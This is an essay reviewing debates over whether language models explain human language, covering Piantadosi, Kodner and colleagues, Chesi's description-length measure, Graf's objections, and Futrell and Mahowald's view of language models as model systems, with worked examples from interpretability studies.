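Van Deemter replies to the engineering view with the example of a company that wants useful captions for a collection of outdoor photos and builds a model of the captions people write. He agrees that performance matters most if the company cares only about this collection. Repeating the evaluation would reduce the chance of error, and a simpler model might be quicker to train. But it makes no difference whether the model would work on other photos or fits what linguists know.

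A company that has paid for a model will probably want it to keep working as its photo collection changes. If the company is farsighted, it will design the model for all collections of the same kind, including indoor photos. Van Deemter says that the company then targets "a far wider class of phenomena" and its work starts to resemble a scientist's. It should therefore care about direct and indirect support, as well as parsimony (the model's simplicity) and performance on its own photos. Direct support is evidence from tests, replications and trials on new kinds of data. Indirect support is the model's plausibility given everything else people know. Van Deemter adds that science and engineering mix in practice, since researchers later studied some practical models as theories of human behaviour.

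The example shows that a good score on one set of photos isn't enough, but not yet that the company has to explain anything. Direct support comes from more tests, which a careful engineer would want anyway. The company needs indirect support only if that support helps predict how the model will do on new photos.

If next year's photos are like this year's, understanding the model or language adds very little to a test of the model's captions. Suppose people accept the captions for 900 out of 1,000 photos picked at random. The true acceptance rate is then very likely within about two percentage points of 90%, regardless of how the model works or what anyone knows about language.

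But next year customers may upload indoor scenes, or want captions in another language or for another purpose. Van Deemter suggests tests for these three kinds of change. A random sample of old photos can't show how well the model will perform after such changes, so someone has to guess how the new data will differ and test for that.

Knowledge of language helps with those guesses. *Targeting the Benchmark* (2020) argues that a language test gets its value from its connection to some capability of language users, and that this capability is hard to specify without terms from theory. *Natural Language Processing RELIES on Linguistics* (Opitz, Wein and Schneider, 2024) discusses a study in which Freitag and colleagues checked automatic measures of translation quality on cases where a negation or the sentiment was reversed. Most of the measures did not penalise the error properly. Opitz and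 colleagues concede that linguistics is "no longer front and center" in building practical systems, but think evaluation still depends on it.

However, only the testers need this knowledge, and they can apply it to a model that has none. They also don't need to explain the linguistic facts they test. To write a test for negation, someone has to know that "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, but not how speakers process negation or why languages express it as they do.

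Van Deemter could answer that models that use some linguistics may cope better with new data. He and two colleagues used newspaper articles, which are longer than the texts used for earlier neural models, to test seven models that choose between pronouns, names and descriptions. A traditional machine-learning model that used features such as grammatical role did best, beating three neural networks. This is evidence for his side, though the company would have found the better model just by running the test.

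### What general-purpose models change

In 2026 the company would probably use a general-purpose model instead of building one for captioning. Such models can already describe indoor and outdoor photos, in many languages and for many purposes. Developers achieved this breadth mainly with more data and more general training. Opitz and colleagues found no specifically linguistic assumptions in the published training procedure of Llama 3.1, a large model that Meta released in 2024. *Language, Language Models, and What We're Talking About* (2026) describes the role of linguistic theories in current model development as "little or absent".

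The most versatile language systems so far came from developers who made little use of linguistic theory, which weakens the argument that a wide target calls for scientific explanation. Popescu-Belis observes that the better these models get at using language, the less their creators seem to understand how that is possible. For widely used languages and common tasks, broad training and testing seem to have been enough to make systems useful, though they don't explain why people write the captions they do.

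Theory has more to offer where there is little data to train or test on. In some indigenous languages of Canada, a single word can combine many meaningful parts, so speakers constantly produce words that no collection of recordings contains. Opitz and colleagues note that a speech recogniser using words as its basic units encounters extreme numbers of unknown words. A linguist could have predicted this problem before anyone collected test data.

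In a 2024 study, language models translated a language with the help of a linguist's grammar book. The largest models did considerably worse than a linguist who was new to the language and had read the same book. Newer models may have narrowed that gap, but a linguist had to write the book, and someone who knows the language still has to check the translations. A company that wants captions in such a language may have only indirect evidence until it can find enough speakers to run a proper test.

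## Whether a model that predicts language well already explains it

Some scientists think that engineers have already explained much of language by building large language models. They consider such a model a theory of language, and a better one than any grammar that linguists have written. Many linguists reply that the model predicts language without explaining it.

The dispute centres on generative linguistics, which Noam Chomsky founded in the 1950s. Generative linguists look for rules that produce all the grammatical sentences of a language and no others, and they ask how children acquire those rules. Children hear only a limited sample of sentences, yet they soon produce and understand new ones. Generative linguists conclude that children must be born with strong expectations about what a grammar can be like. They call this the argument from the poverty of the stimulus.

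### Language models as theories

Piantadosi (2024) argues in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* that the success of these models undermines that conclusion. The models learned to write grammatical sentences even though their designers trained them only to predict text and built in none of the principles that generative linguists had called necessary, such as restrictions on which word a pronoun can refer to.

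One of Piantadosi's examples is a kind of question that linguists have long used to argue for innate knowledge. To turn "The accordion that is being repaired is out in the rain" into a question, a speaker has to move the second "is" to the front. A child who moved the first one would say "Is the accordion that being repaired is out in the rain?" ChatGPT formed the question correctly in early 2023. Piantadosi argues that if a network can learn this from text alone, the rule need not be innate.

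He calls such a network a theory because of what training does. Imagine a physicist who doesn't know whether gravity weakens in proportion to the distance *r* or to its square. One equation can cover both possibilities:

*F* = *α*/*r* + (1 − *α*)/*r*²

If the measurements fit best when *α* is close to 0, the inverse-square law wins, and if they fit best when *α* is close to 1, the other law does. Choosing the number amounts to choosing the theory. A neural network has billions of such numbers, so training it means searching a vast space of possible theories. The physicist could also have written the equation like this:

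*F* = (*α*(*r* − 1) + 1) / log((*e*^*r*)^*r*)

This gives exactly the same forces, but it takes some work to see which value of *α* stands for which law. Piantadosi thinks a trained network contains its theory in a similarly unreadable form.

### Rolling balls and laughing men

*Large language models are better than theoretical linguists at theoretical linguistics* (Ambridge and Blything, 2024) makes the case for one area of grammar. English speakers can say both "The ball rolled" and "Someone rolled the ball". They can say "The man laughed" but not "Someone laughed the man", so they say "Someone made the man laugh" instead. These judgments come in degrees. For example, speakers accept "The magician's spell vanished Lisa" more readily than "The magician vanished Lisa".

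Many grammars list, for each verb, whether it can take an object. Ambridge and Blything grant that these grammars get the broad facts right, but complain that they are not specific enough to predict how acceptable a particular sentence is. Another theory holds that people who often hear "made the man laugh" come to avoid "laughed the man". This theory predicts a ranking of verbs from their frequencies, and several studies support it. But to calculate the frequencies, a researcher has to decide whether "She laughed him out of town" counts as a use of "laugh" with an object, which the theory doesn't settle.

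Ambridge and Blything asked text-davinci-002, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, to rate sentences of both kinds on a five-point scale. For each verb, they calculated how much higher the model rated the version with "made", and compared this with adult speakers' preferences from an earlier study. The correlation was 0.92, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The raw ratings correlated at 0.84 for sentences with "made" and 0.90 for those without.

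The model's training text may have included linguists' discussions of these verbs, so a test with invented verbs gives stronger evidence. Ambridge and Blything defined three new verbs, meaning to laugh, fall or disappear in a particular way, and gave them to a related but less capable model. It preferred "The magician made the rabbit [verb]" to "The magician [verb] the rabbit" by about 75 to 25, with similar results for all three. They call the test informal. All three verbs need "made", so a model that always favoured "made" would have done just as well. A fairer test would include an invented verb for a way of rolling, which would not need "made".

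Ambridge and Blything say that "the model is the theory". A reviewer objected that human speakers also give reliable judgments, and nobody calls a speaker a theory. Ambridge and Blything reply that engineers built the model and had to decide how it would process text and learn. They argue that different decisions would have produced better or worse predictions, so the decisions, written in thousands of lines of code, are a theory of how people acquire language.

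On this reply, the theory is the model's design rather than the trained model. The design contains no information about "laugh", and the same code trained on Finnish text would yield a model of Finnish. Chesi (2025), in *A conclusive remark on linguistic theorizing and language modeling*, makes the same distinction from the perspective of generative linguistics. He compares the trained model to an adult's knowledge of a language, and the network's design to whatever a child brings to learning one. If this comparison is right, only the design could compete with a theory of innate knowledge, and critics of the trained model's inner workings have been criticizing the wrong thing.

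### Birds, planes and planets

*Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (Kodner, Payne and Heinz, 2023) replies to an early version of Piantadosi's chapter. It begins by noting that children encounter at most about ten million words a year, whereas GPT-3 learned from 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Piantadosi answers that a network probably needs most of this text to learn about the world rather than about grammar. He cites Zhang and colleagues, who found that models trained on 10 to 100 million words captured most features of syntax.

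Kodner and colleagues also argue that the networks learn under constraints. They cite an experiment in which Kharitonov and Chaabouni trained several kinds of network on a few examples that fitted two rules, one about the order of the items and one about how they group together. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, learned the grouping rule, while some other types learned the order rule. Since the examples fitted both rules equally well, these preferences must have come from the networks' design. Kodner and colleagues ask what such a preference is if not a form of innate grammar. Piantadosi replies that every learner has some tendencies, but they need not be specific to language or take the form that Chomsky proposed.

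Piantadosi seems to have the stronger argument. He attacks the claim that learners need particular grammatical rules from the start, and a preference for grouping is much weaker than that. But the networks show only that learning without those rules is possible, and children might still have them. Suzuki and Sugawara (2026), in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, accordingly count such results as how-possibly explanations and say that current models don't yet provide how-actually ones.

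Even if the models learned from as little language as children do, Kodner and colleagues would not accept them as theories. They write that "scientific theories must provide interpretable explanations, not just predictions". Aeroplanes fly, but studying them would not explain how birds fly. Researchers can train a neural network to predict how three bodies move under each other's gravity, a problem with no general closed-form solution, but nobody suggests that the network should replace Newton's theory.

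In their best-known comparison, Kodner and colleagues liken language models to the astronomy of Ptolemy and theoretical linguistics to that of Copernicus. Ptolemy put the earth at the centre of the universe. To match the observed movements of the planets, astronomers in his tradition had each planet travel on a small circle, an epicycle, whose centre travelled on a larger one. They fitted the observations very well by adding and adjusting circles. When Copernicus proposed that the planets go round the sun, his theory predicted their positions less accurately, but it was a step towards the right explanation, and later versions were both simpler and more accurate.

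The comparison is a good warning against choosing a theory by its accuracy at one moment. It is less useful as an argument for interpretable theories, because epicycles are interpretable. Ptolemy's astronomy failed because the planets don't move that way. Copernicus also had a worked-out system that gave positions for the planets. Piantadosi complains that generative linguists, by contrast, have not entered a theory in SyntaxGym, a public collection of grammar tests on which a version of GPT-2 scored nearly 90%. Chesi, who works in the generative tradition himself, concedes this point in *Is it the end of (generative) linguistics as we know it?* (2024).

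Kodner and colleagues use agreement as an example of what a linguistic theory can explain. English speakers say "I say she walks", not "I say she walk". In Minimalism, Chomsky's most recent framework, the grammar copies the person and number of the subject onto the verb, and it finds the subject by its place in the structure of the sentence rather than by counting words. So no language should make its verbs agree with whatever noun comes third. A model trained on English can produce the right verb forms without giving any reason to expect that no language has such a rule. In *Large Language Models*, a response to Ambridge and Blything, Müller (2025) likewise thinks that the models will probably be of limited use for generalising across languages, even though they make innate grammar less plausible.

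Piantadosi accepts that a language model may not explain why languages are as they are. He points out that Newton's laws don't explain why those laws hold rather than others, and that Chomsky's own explanations soon end in an assumption that some operation is simple or innate. This is a fair reply to anyone who wants every explanation to be explained in turn. But it doesn't help much with grammatical agreement, where the linguists' theory rules something out in other languages and a model of English does not.

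### The "lack of explanation" argument

In 2025, the *Italian Journal of Linguistics* published a set of replies to Chesi (2024), who had asked whether generative linguistics was finished. In one of them, titled *No*, Onea, Kobayashi and Wurmbrand (2025) accept that language models are useful tools for linguists but deny that the models can be compared to linguistic theories.

In his closing remark, Chesi reports that almost all the replies distinguish simulating language from explaining it. He calls their shared objection the "lack of explanation" argument, which holds that the models' predictions don't rest on any intelligible or consistent hypothesis. He attributes two versions of it to Ginsburg (2025), in *Large Language Models and Minimalism*. The first is that the models describe language at the wrong level to explain the human ability behind it. The second is that the models can't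 serve as theories because nobody can understand how they produce their output.

Some contributors add that a large enough neural network can approximate practically any pattern, so its success with language reveals nothing about language. Chesi considers this argument risky for linguists, because the unrestricted rewriting rules of early generative grammar could also describe any pattern that a computer can. Linguists responded by looking for the right restrictions, and could do the same with networks. Piantadosi similarly argues that a trained network makes one particular set of predictions, which can be wrong.

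Researchers in each camp have some answer to most of the other camp's points, but they still disagree about what counts as an explanation. *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* (2025) rejects both extremes and argues that linguists can learn from the models without giving up theories of linguistic structure.

### Whether people have to understand an explanation

Critics of the models often confuse the demand that an explanation describe what really happens in speakers with the demand that people be able to understand it. People understand the aeroplane and Ptolemy's epicycles, so these examples fail only the first demand.

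Suppose neuroscientists discovered that the brain performs the same billions of calculations as a language model, and that no shorter description predicts what people say. The model would describe the real mechanism, but nobody could follow it from beginning to end. Piantadosi, Ambridge and Blything would say that it explains language, but Kodner and colleagues demand "interpretable explanations", which implies that it doesn't, or at least not yet.

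The model could explain language too on Hempel's account, which doesn't require an explanation to be intelligible and which van Deemter adopts in its statistical form. The law would be that English speakers tend to find a sentence about as acceptable as a certain long calculation indicates. For the sentence "Someone laughed the man", this law would imply a high probability that speakers reject it. The law would still have to do more than summarize the ratings already collected, so a good test with invented verbs matters.

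Piantadosi gives two reasons why a theory need not make intuitive sense. First, there may be no simple theory of why a share has a certain price today or why an oxygen molecule hits a particular spot on someone's eyeball, and there might be none for language either. Second, physicists accept quantum mechanics although they find it deeply counterintuitive.

Ambridge and Blything go further and call intuitive interpretability "a fatal flaw, not a feature". They argue that a theory has to treat all verbs with an object as one class to remain easy to grasp, even though these verbs differ in hundreds of small ways that affect what speakers accept. They think linguists' theories predict badly because they are simple.

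The examples from physics don't quite support this. Quantum mechanics is counterintuitive, but physicists can write down its equations and derive results from them, which nobody can do by hand with the weights of GPT-3. Nobody can predict where a given gas molecule will strike, but everyone can understand why a heated balloon expands. Language might also combine details too complex to trace with simple regularities. A model could then be the best predictor of single judgments but a poor guide to the regularities. A correlation of 0.92 for one group of verbs doesn't show whether language is like this, which is an empirical question.

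Linguists who insist on intelligibility also face a problem, because a sense of understanding can mislead. Hao (2025) writes in *Generative linguistics, Large Language Models, and the social nature of scientific success* that "formal vagueness and data idealization can enhance a reader's feeling of understanding". So a vague theory may seem to explain more than a precise one, just as a plausible rationale may seem to explain a model's decision.

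Suzuki and Sugawara complain that neither camp defines explanation, and conclude that the two disagree partly over what the word means. But the definition affects research, because someone who accepts a perfect predictor as an explanation has finished once it exists, while someone who wants to understand language still has to look for a shorter account of what the predictor does.

Chesi suggests that the two camps may be looking for simplicity in different places. Researchers who work with neural networks find it in the units and connections, which do only elementary arithmetic, and expect complicated behaviour to emerge from them. Minimalists look for it in the operations that combine words into phrases. He doubts that appeals to "genuine explanation" will settle the disagreement, because those who use the phrase rarely say how to measure it.

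### Two small grammars

Chesi proposes to measure how much a theory covers and how long it is. He defines one theory as more adequate than another if it captures more data with fewer instructions. The idea comes from minimum description length, a method for choosing between theories by how well they compress the data.

He tries it out on two miniature grammars that Chomsky had published in 2021. Let *Y* stand for "read", *W* for "the book" and *B* for "in the library". An arrow means that the phrase *X* can consist of whatever follows:

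- G1: *X* → *YWB*, *X* → *YW*
- G2: *X* → *BWY*, *X* → *YW*

G1 produces "read the book in the library" and "read the book". G2 produces "in the library the book read" and "read the book". Both grammars have two rules and the same number of symbols, but Chomsky holds that only G1 offers a genuine explanation, because it captures that "in the library" is optional. He concludes that the size of a grammar is not what matters.

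Chesi draws the opposite conclusion. Both rules of G1 begin with *YW*, so one can merge them into *X* → *YW*(*B*), where the brackets mark *B* as optional. The rules of G2 have no such shared part. Merging them into *X* → (*B*)*WY* would keep the first rule but replace "read the book" with "the book read".

Suppose a simple code has eight signs: the four letters, the arrow, a comma and the two brackets. Each sign then takes three bits.

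| Grammar | As first written | Shortest version | Length of shortest version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| G1 | 10 signs, 30 bits | *X* → *YW*(*B*) | 7 signs, 21 bits |
| G2 | 10 signs, 30 bits | *X* → *BWY*, *X* → *YW* | 10 signs, 30 bits |

The grammar that Chomsky preferred is also the one that compresses, because it contains the generalisation that the phrase stays the same whether or not *B* follows. Chesi concludes that description length can serve as a measurable substitute for "genuine explanation". Description length does not measure whether people can understand a theory, and Chesi acknowledges that he has put intelligibility in the background.

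He also reports that a bare-bones program for combining words into sentences takes up less than 300 bytes with a vocabulary of three words and about 5.5 megabytes with 300,000. GPT-3 takes up about 350 gigabytes, more than 60,000 times as much as the larger version. But as Chesi notes, the bare-bones program puts no restrictions on how words combine, so it would also produce endless nonsense. A fair comparison would need a grammar that covers as much of English as GPT-3 does, and nobody has written one.

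### Graf's objection and Chesi's answer

In *The dose makes the poison*, Graf (2025) objects that description length is less neutral than it appears. It is the length of the grammar plus the length of the data when encoded with that grammar. A sentence takes as many bits as its surprisal, so a grammar that makes the observed sentences probable gives them short codes. The total therefore depends on which sentences the researcher collects and how many.

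In an invented example, one grammar is 1,000 bits long and encodes an average sentence in 20 bits, while another is 3,000 bits long and encodes it in 19.9 bits. With 1,000 sentences, the short grammar has the smaller total, at 21,000 bits compared with 22,900. With a million sentences, the long grammar has the smaller total, at 19,903,000 bits compared with 20,001,000, and the difference in length between the two grammars is only about 0.01% of the total.

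Graf takes this point from Ermolaeva, who used the method to compare Minimalist analyses in 2023 and listed its limits. The method can favour grammars that fit the examples without generalising if the collection is very small, and its results depend almost entirely on the data if the collection is very large and varied. Linguists would have to use large collections because small ones are unreliable, but then the simplicity of the grammar, which is what they care about, would hardly affect the results.

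Piantadosi can also appeal to description length, for the other side, because training a language model to make its text as probable as possible is the same as looking for the shortest encoding of that text. He emphasises the length of the encoded text, where the models do well, and Chesi emphasises the length of the model or grammar itself, where a compact grammar has the advantage.

Graf also complains that researchers have to make many arbitrary choices about the code. Suppose the code in Chesi's example had square brackets instead of round ones, and *YW*[*B*] meant *YW* when *B* is absent and *BWY* when it is present. G2 would then shrink to *X* → *YW*[*B*], which has seven signs, and G1 could not be shortened below ten. Linguists find round brackets more natural because they know that languages often have optional phrases and seldom reverse a whole phrase to add one. The code already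 contains some of the knowledge that the measure was supposed to supply.

Graf prefers to measure simplicity by how much memory a grammar requires. In an invented language where *a* and *o* never occur in the same word as *i*, "babobi" is not a possible word. A listener who stores every sound has to remember the last two to notice the clash, because a consonant always stands between the vowels. A listener who stores only vowels has to remember just one. Graf applies the same idea to syntax and finds that one of two rules with the same effect needs extra memory and the other doesn't. This measure ties simplicity to something speakers might have, but only if their memory works as the analysis assumes.

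In his answer, Chesi admits that a large body of text could obscure the grammar, but he doesn't think linguists need so much data. He thinks a few well-chosen contrasts are enough, such as "The author that the senators hurt is good" against the same sentence with "are", provided that the competing theories disagree about them. Linguists can set aside the remaining data, at least for now, as "data dust". Chesi also responds to the worry that one could go on adding contrasts forever. He replies that each contrast must separate two actual theories, so the list would be endless only if there were endlessly many theories.

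He would also compare only grammars that generate an infinite set of sentences equally well. This answers Ermolaeva's warning about small collections, because a list of examples could not compete, and when coverage is equal only the length of the grammar matters. But the systems that Piantadosi and the linguists disagree about cover very different amounts of language. Someone also has to decide which data are dust, and a theory's supporters may be tempted to count its failures as dust. Chesi's answer also leaves the choice of code as arbitrary as before.

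The size of a language model as a theory depends on which part is measured. The 350 gigabytes are the settings of the trained network, but Ambridge and Blything regard the code as the theory. Two people who both have the training program could send each other a text word by word while training identical copies of the network on it, using the copies' predictions to encode and decode each next word. They would never have to send the settings, so the theory would be only as long as the program, which could well be shorter than Chesi's 300,000-word lexicon. The theory might then score very well on Chesi's measure, but a linguist could read the whole program and still not know why nobody says "Someone laughed the man".

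## The case for studying language models as model systems

A model system is something scientists study in place of a thing that is harder to experiment on. Geneticists, for example, have learned much about human heredity from fruit flies, even though a fly is not a theory of heredity. The linguists Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald think language models can serve as model systems for human language. In *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models*, they argue that no language model is a complete theory of language, but that researchers can learn about language by explaining how one works.

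The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article with commentaries. Two commentators, Rawski and Heinz, called its middle position an illusion that hides an attack on linguistics. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) reply that linguistic theory still contains the best available account of what speakers know.

Another commentator, Resnik, asks why anyone should expect the mechanisms of language models and people to match, since the two have no common origin, unlike flies and people, which inherited many of the same genes. Sharks find prey by sensing electric fields and dolphins by listening for echoes, but Futrell and Mahowald answer that dolphin scientists who could probe a shark's brain would still learn which of their assumptions about catching prey hold only for dolphins, and whether a different mechanism leads to different behaviour.

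Futrell and Mahowald also expect some similarity between language models and people, based on an argument from Cao and Yamins. An easy problem, such as sorting a list of numbers, has many solutions, but a hard one that imposes many demands at once probably has few, so different systems that solve it should resemble each other. This seems to have happened with vision. Neural networks trained to recognise objects developed edge detectors in their early layers, like those in the early stages of animal vision, and their later layers corresponded to later stages in the primate brain. Resnik doubts that the argument applies to language, because language splits into separate subproblems such as sound, grammar and meaning. Futrell and Mahowald think that people process these together far more than he allows. The argument gives researchers a reason to look inside language models, but they still have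 to check what is there.

### Two mistaken reasons for not looking

Futrell and Mahowald trace many objections to what they call the String Statistics Strawman, an argument in four steps:

1. Language is a formal system that generates sentences from structures.
2. Language models are statistical and learn from strings of words.
3. Chomsky showed in 1957 that the statistics of strings cannot characterise such a system.
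4. Therefore, language models do not model language.

Chomsky compared "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical but meaningless, with "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless", which is both meaningless and ungrammatical. He argued that a statistical model would reject both equally, since presumably nobody had ever said either. This was a fair point about programs that counted short sequences of words.

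Even in a modern network, a sentence's probability doesn't measure how grammatical it is. Futrell and Mahowald's article reports that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, gives "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵. The ungrammatical string is about 64 times more probable because its words are more common. Researchers therefore compare sentences that differ in a single word, such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and the same sentence with "is". In one such test, GPT-2 gave the right verb a higher probability for every plural subject and for 79% of singular ones, while people get 85% right on this task.

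The argument's conclusion does not follow, because a system can learn from strings and still represent something else. Children learn from sound waves, but nobody concludes that they can represent only sounds. A grammar that assigns probabilities to its rules is both statistical and hierarchical. Experiments are needed to determine whether a particular network has learned anything like this.

The other mistake is the As Good As It Gets Assumption, which treats the limits of current models, or of current research on them, as limits in principle. In 1988, Steven Pinker and Alan Prince criticised an early neural network that formed English past tenses. Much of their criticism concerned "Wickelphones", the units in which the network encoded sounds. Futrell and Mahowald agree that these were a bad choice, but later networks did not use them. Today's critics complain that the research relies too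 much on written English and on models that have read far more than any child hears. But researchers can train models on speech, other languages or less text, and Futrell and Mahowald estimate that training a small model at home uses about 36 cents' worth of electricity.

Researchers could use this reply to excuse any failure, since a later model might always succeed. Futrell and Mahowald do say it would be informative if models could not learn some structures from as much language as people get, but they don't say how many failed attempts it would take to establish this.

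### What questions and clefts have in common

In the sentence "The bagel, I liked", nothing follows "liked" because its object is at the front. Linguists call the object the filler and the empty place after the verb the gap. Many English constructions contain a filler and a gap, including questions ("Who did the man like?"), relative clauses ("the boy who the man liked") and clefts ("It was the boy that the man liked"). Linguistic theories largely agree that these constructions share much of their structure, although each has its own quirks.

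Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, tested whether a language model also handles these constructions alike or uses a separate mechanism for each. Earlier studies of networks' behaviour had mixed results. Howitt and colleagues, for example, trained networks on some of the constructions and found that the networks improved little on others.

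Boguraev and colleagues wrote pairs of sentences for seven constructions, where the sentences in each pair differed in whether they had a gap. "I wonder who the man liked" is complete, so a full stop should come next. "I wonder if the man liked" still needs an object, such as "him". They gave these pairs to three models of the Pythia family, whose training data and settings are public. They mainly report on the smallest of the three, which has 1.4 billion parameters.

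One can picture the model's internal state at each word and each layer as a point in space, with the numbers in it as coordinates. Boguraev and colleagues looked for a single direction in this space that carries the information about the gap. Let *b* be the state for the sentence without a gap, *s* the state for the sentence with one, and *a* a direction of length 1. The intervention replaces *b* with

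*b* + (*s*·*a* − *b*·*a*)*a*

The product *s*·*a* measures how far *s* extends in the direction *a*. In an invented example where each vector has two numbers, let *a* be (0.6, 0.8), *b* be (5, 0) and *s* be (0, 10). Then *b* extends 3 units in the direction *a* and *s* extends 8. The intervention therefore moves *b* by 5 units along *a*, to (8, 4). The new state matches *s* in that one direction and is otherwise the same as *b*.

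The researchers left the model unchanged and trained only *a*, until the intervention made the model predict a full stop after "I wonder if the man liked". They then tested the direction on constructions they had not used to find it. "It was clear that the man liked" needs an object, whereas the cleft "It was the boy that the man liked" does not. If a direction learned from other constructions also makes the model predict a full stop after "It was clear that the man liked", the model must handle clefts partly as it handles those constructions.

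A direction might also work just by making full stops more likely. To rule this out, Boguraev and colleagues included pairs such as "Last night some man ran" and "Yesterday that boy liked". The first can end there and the second needs an object, but neither contains a filler. A second control used the choice between "is" and "are", which depends on a distant noun but involves no gap.

The directions carried over to constructions missing from their training significantly more than to either control. In sentences with one clause, this was true at every position from the filler to the verb. The effect was stronger when the fillers in the training and test sentences were all people or all things. Linguists would not expect this, since the choice between "who" and "what" doesn't change the structure.

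Embedded questions and relative clauses shared noticeably less of the mechanism than the other constructions did. Directions learned from some constructions worked on many others, while some constructions mostly benefited from directions learned elsewhere. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) summarises the pattern as transfer from frequent constructions, such as questions with "who" or "what", to rare ones, such as "Actually, the boy the man liked". The mechanism also did not seem to carry over between sentences with one clause and sentences with two. This fits badly with grammars that treat "Who did the man like?" and "Who did she say the man liked?" as cases of the same dependency, and suggests that the model's version is less abstract than the linguists'.

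The experiment supports the conclusion that these English constructions have enough in common for a learner with no built-in notion of a gap to treat them partly alike. It offers only hypotheses about English speakers. People tend to reuse a sentence structure they have just encountered, especially if some of the words are the same, so psychologists could test whether hearing a common construction makes a rare one easier to produce, and whether the reverse effect is weaker. Boguraev and colleagues suggest that the effects of frequency and filler type could motivate changes to linguistic theory, but changing a theory of what English speakers know would first require evidence of these effects in speakers.

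### Grammatical concepts across languages

Similar work compares languages rather than constructions. In their reply, Futrell and Mahowald argue that models learn more than the surface patterns of each language, citing *Large language models share representations of latent grammatical concepts across typologically diverse languages* (Brinkmann et al., 2025).

Suppose a researcher finds the direction in a model's internal state that marks English nouns as plural, then shifts the state along that direction while the model processes Turkish. If the model now predicts a Turkish plural ending, it uses the same representation of "plural" for both languages, although the endings look nothing alike.

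Such a result would suggest that linguists are right to use the same category for both languages, because the category also helps a system whose only task is to predict text. It wouldn't show that children are born with the category. Reusing categories across languages is more efficient for a network that has to predict many of them, and translations in its training text may encourage this reuse, but neither explanation applies to a child who hears only Turkish.

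The shared categories may also differ from those in textbooks. Papadimitriou and colleagues found that a network clearly represented which nouns were subjects, but represented some as more subject-like than others. The dog in "The dog chased the cat" would count as more of a subject than the dog in "The dog slept" or "The dog was chased". Some linguists had long argued that grammatical categories are graded in this way, and the network shows that a system with such categories can process language well.

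Kodner and colleagues complain that we can learn nothing about other languages from a model of English. Models trained on many languages partly answer this complaint, but its underlying concern was languages that don't exist, such as one whose verbs agree with whatever noun comes third. A concept shared by all the languages in a model's training text doesn't explain why no such language is among them.

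### Grammar as a real pattern

Futrell and Mahowald argue that researchers would still need a word like "subject" even if they could trace every calculation in a network. They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who imagines aliens who can predict where every atom in a person's body will go but have no concept of beliefs or desires. The aliens could predict that a clump of atoms will move towards a coffee shop, but they would miss the much shorter account that the person wants coffee and believes that the shop sells it. That account also predicts what the person will do if the shop is shut. Dennett calls beliefs real patterns because describing people in terms of beliefs compresses a mass of detail and still gives good predictions.

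Arithmetic provides a simpler case. Dividing 3227 by 555 gives 5.8144144144…, in which 144 repeats forever. Anyone who notices the repetition can work out that the millionth digit after the decimal point is 4 without calculating the digits before it.

On this view, "subject" and "gap" are real because they compress the facts of language in the same way, even if no single part of a brain or network corresponds to them. This is close to Chesi's proposal to prefer theories that capture more data with fewer instructions. But Chesi uses compression to rank theories, while Futrell and Mahowald use it to argue that networks have not made linguistic structure superfluous.

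In a commentary on the article, the philosopher Raphaël Millière agrees with most of this but thinks it understates what researchers can find. Many stable statistical regularities would count as real patterns, whereas a grammar also specifies how to build a sentence step by step. He wants to test whether a network carries out a particular procedure.

A network could produce "is" after "The key to the cabinet" by making the verb agree with either the subject or the nearest noun. To test which procedure it follows, a researcher can replace the part of the network's state that seems to hold the subject's number with the corresponding part from "The keys to the cabinet". The output should change to "are" if the network uses the subject and the researcher has found the right part, but it should stay the same if the network uses the nearest noun. Repeating such swaps over many sentences and many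 parts of the network can support one procedure over the other.

Any network would count as following any procedure if the scheme for matching its states to the procedure's steps were complicated enough. Millière therefore allows only simple matching schemes and requires the procedure to predict how the network responds to new interventions and unfamiliar inputs. Futrell and Mahowald welcome such tests but expect less clear-cut answers. They also warn that an overly flexible method can find structure that isn't there.

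Millière is right that a real pattern need not be a mechanism. The aliens could learn to talk about beliefs and still not know how a brain forms one. Likewise, if grammar is a real pattern, we are justified in using it to describe both people and networks, but that doesn't show that the two work alike.

### What a possible mechanism can refute

Suzuki and Sugawara explain how a model can be informative even if it works nothing like what it represents. Their main example is the economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregated cities. He placed two kinds of symbol on a grid to represent households from two groups. Each household wants at least a certain share of its neighbours, say a third, to belong to its own group, and moves if too few do.

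On a grid, a household away from the edge has eight neighbours, so it is content even if only three are of its own kind and five are of the other. If the two groups alternated like the squares of a chessboard, each of these households would have four neighbours of its own kind and nobody would want to move. But suppose a household has three similar neighbours, and one of them leaves and someone from the other group moves in. The household now has only two similar neighbours out of eight, or 25%, so it leaves as well. Its departure takes a similar neighbour away from others, some of whom may then want to leave too. Moves of this kind can end in separate neighbourhoods that no household was looking for.

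This is only a how-possibly explanation, since Schelling didn't try to show that real cities work like his grid. A how-actually explanation of segregation in a real city would have to identify the causes at work there, which might include racist landlords or discriminatory laws. Schelling's model can't rule these out, but it does undermine the belief that segregation can arise only from strong prejudice or systematic discrimination.

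Suzuki and Sugawara apply this to linguistics, where many influential claims are about what is necessary, such as the claim that children need innate expectations about grammar. If a network learns a pattern without a constraint that was supposedly necessary for learning it, the claim is false, even if the network is very unlike a child.

A network that learns a rule without an innate constraint can make it less likely that children have that constraint, but doesn't rule it out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a linguist thinks there is a 60% chance that no learner could learn the rule without the constraint, in which case children must have it. If the rule can be learned without it, the linguist still thinks there is a 30% chance that children have it, based on other evidence such as how quickly they learn or what all languages have in common. The overall probability that children have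 the constraint is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72. When a network learns the rule without the constraint, it shows that the constraint isn't necessary, and the probability falls from 72% to 30%.

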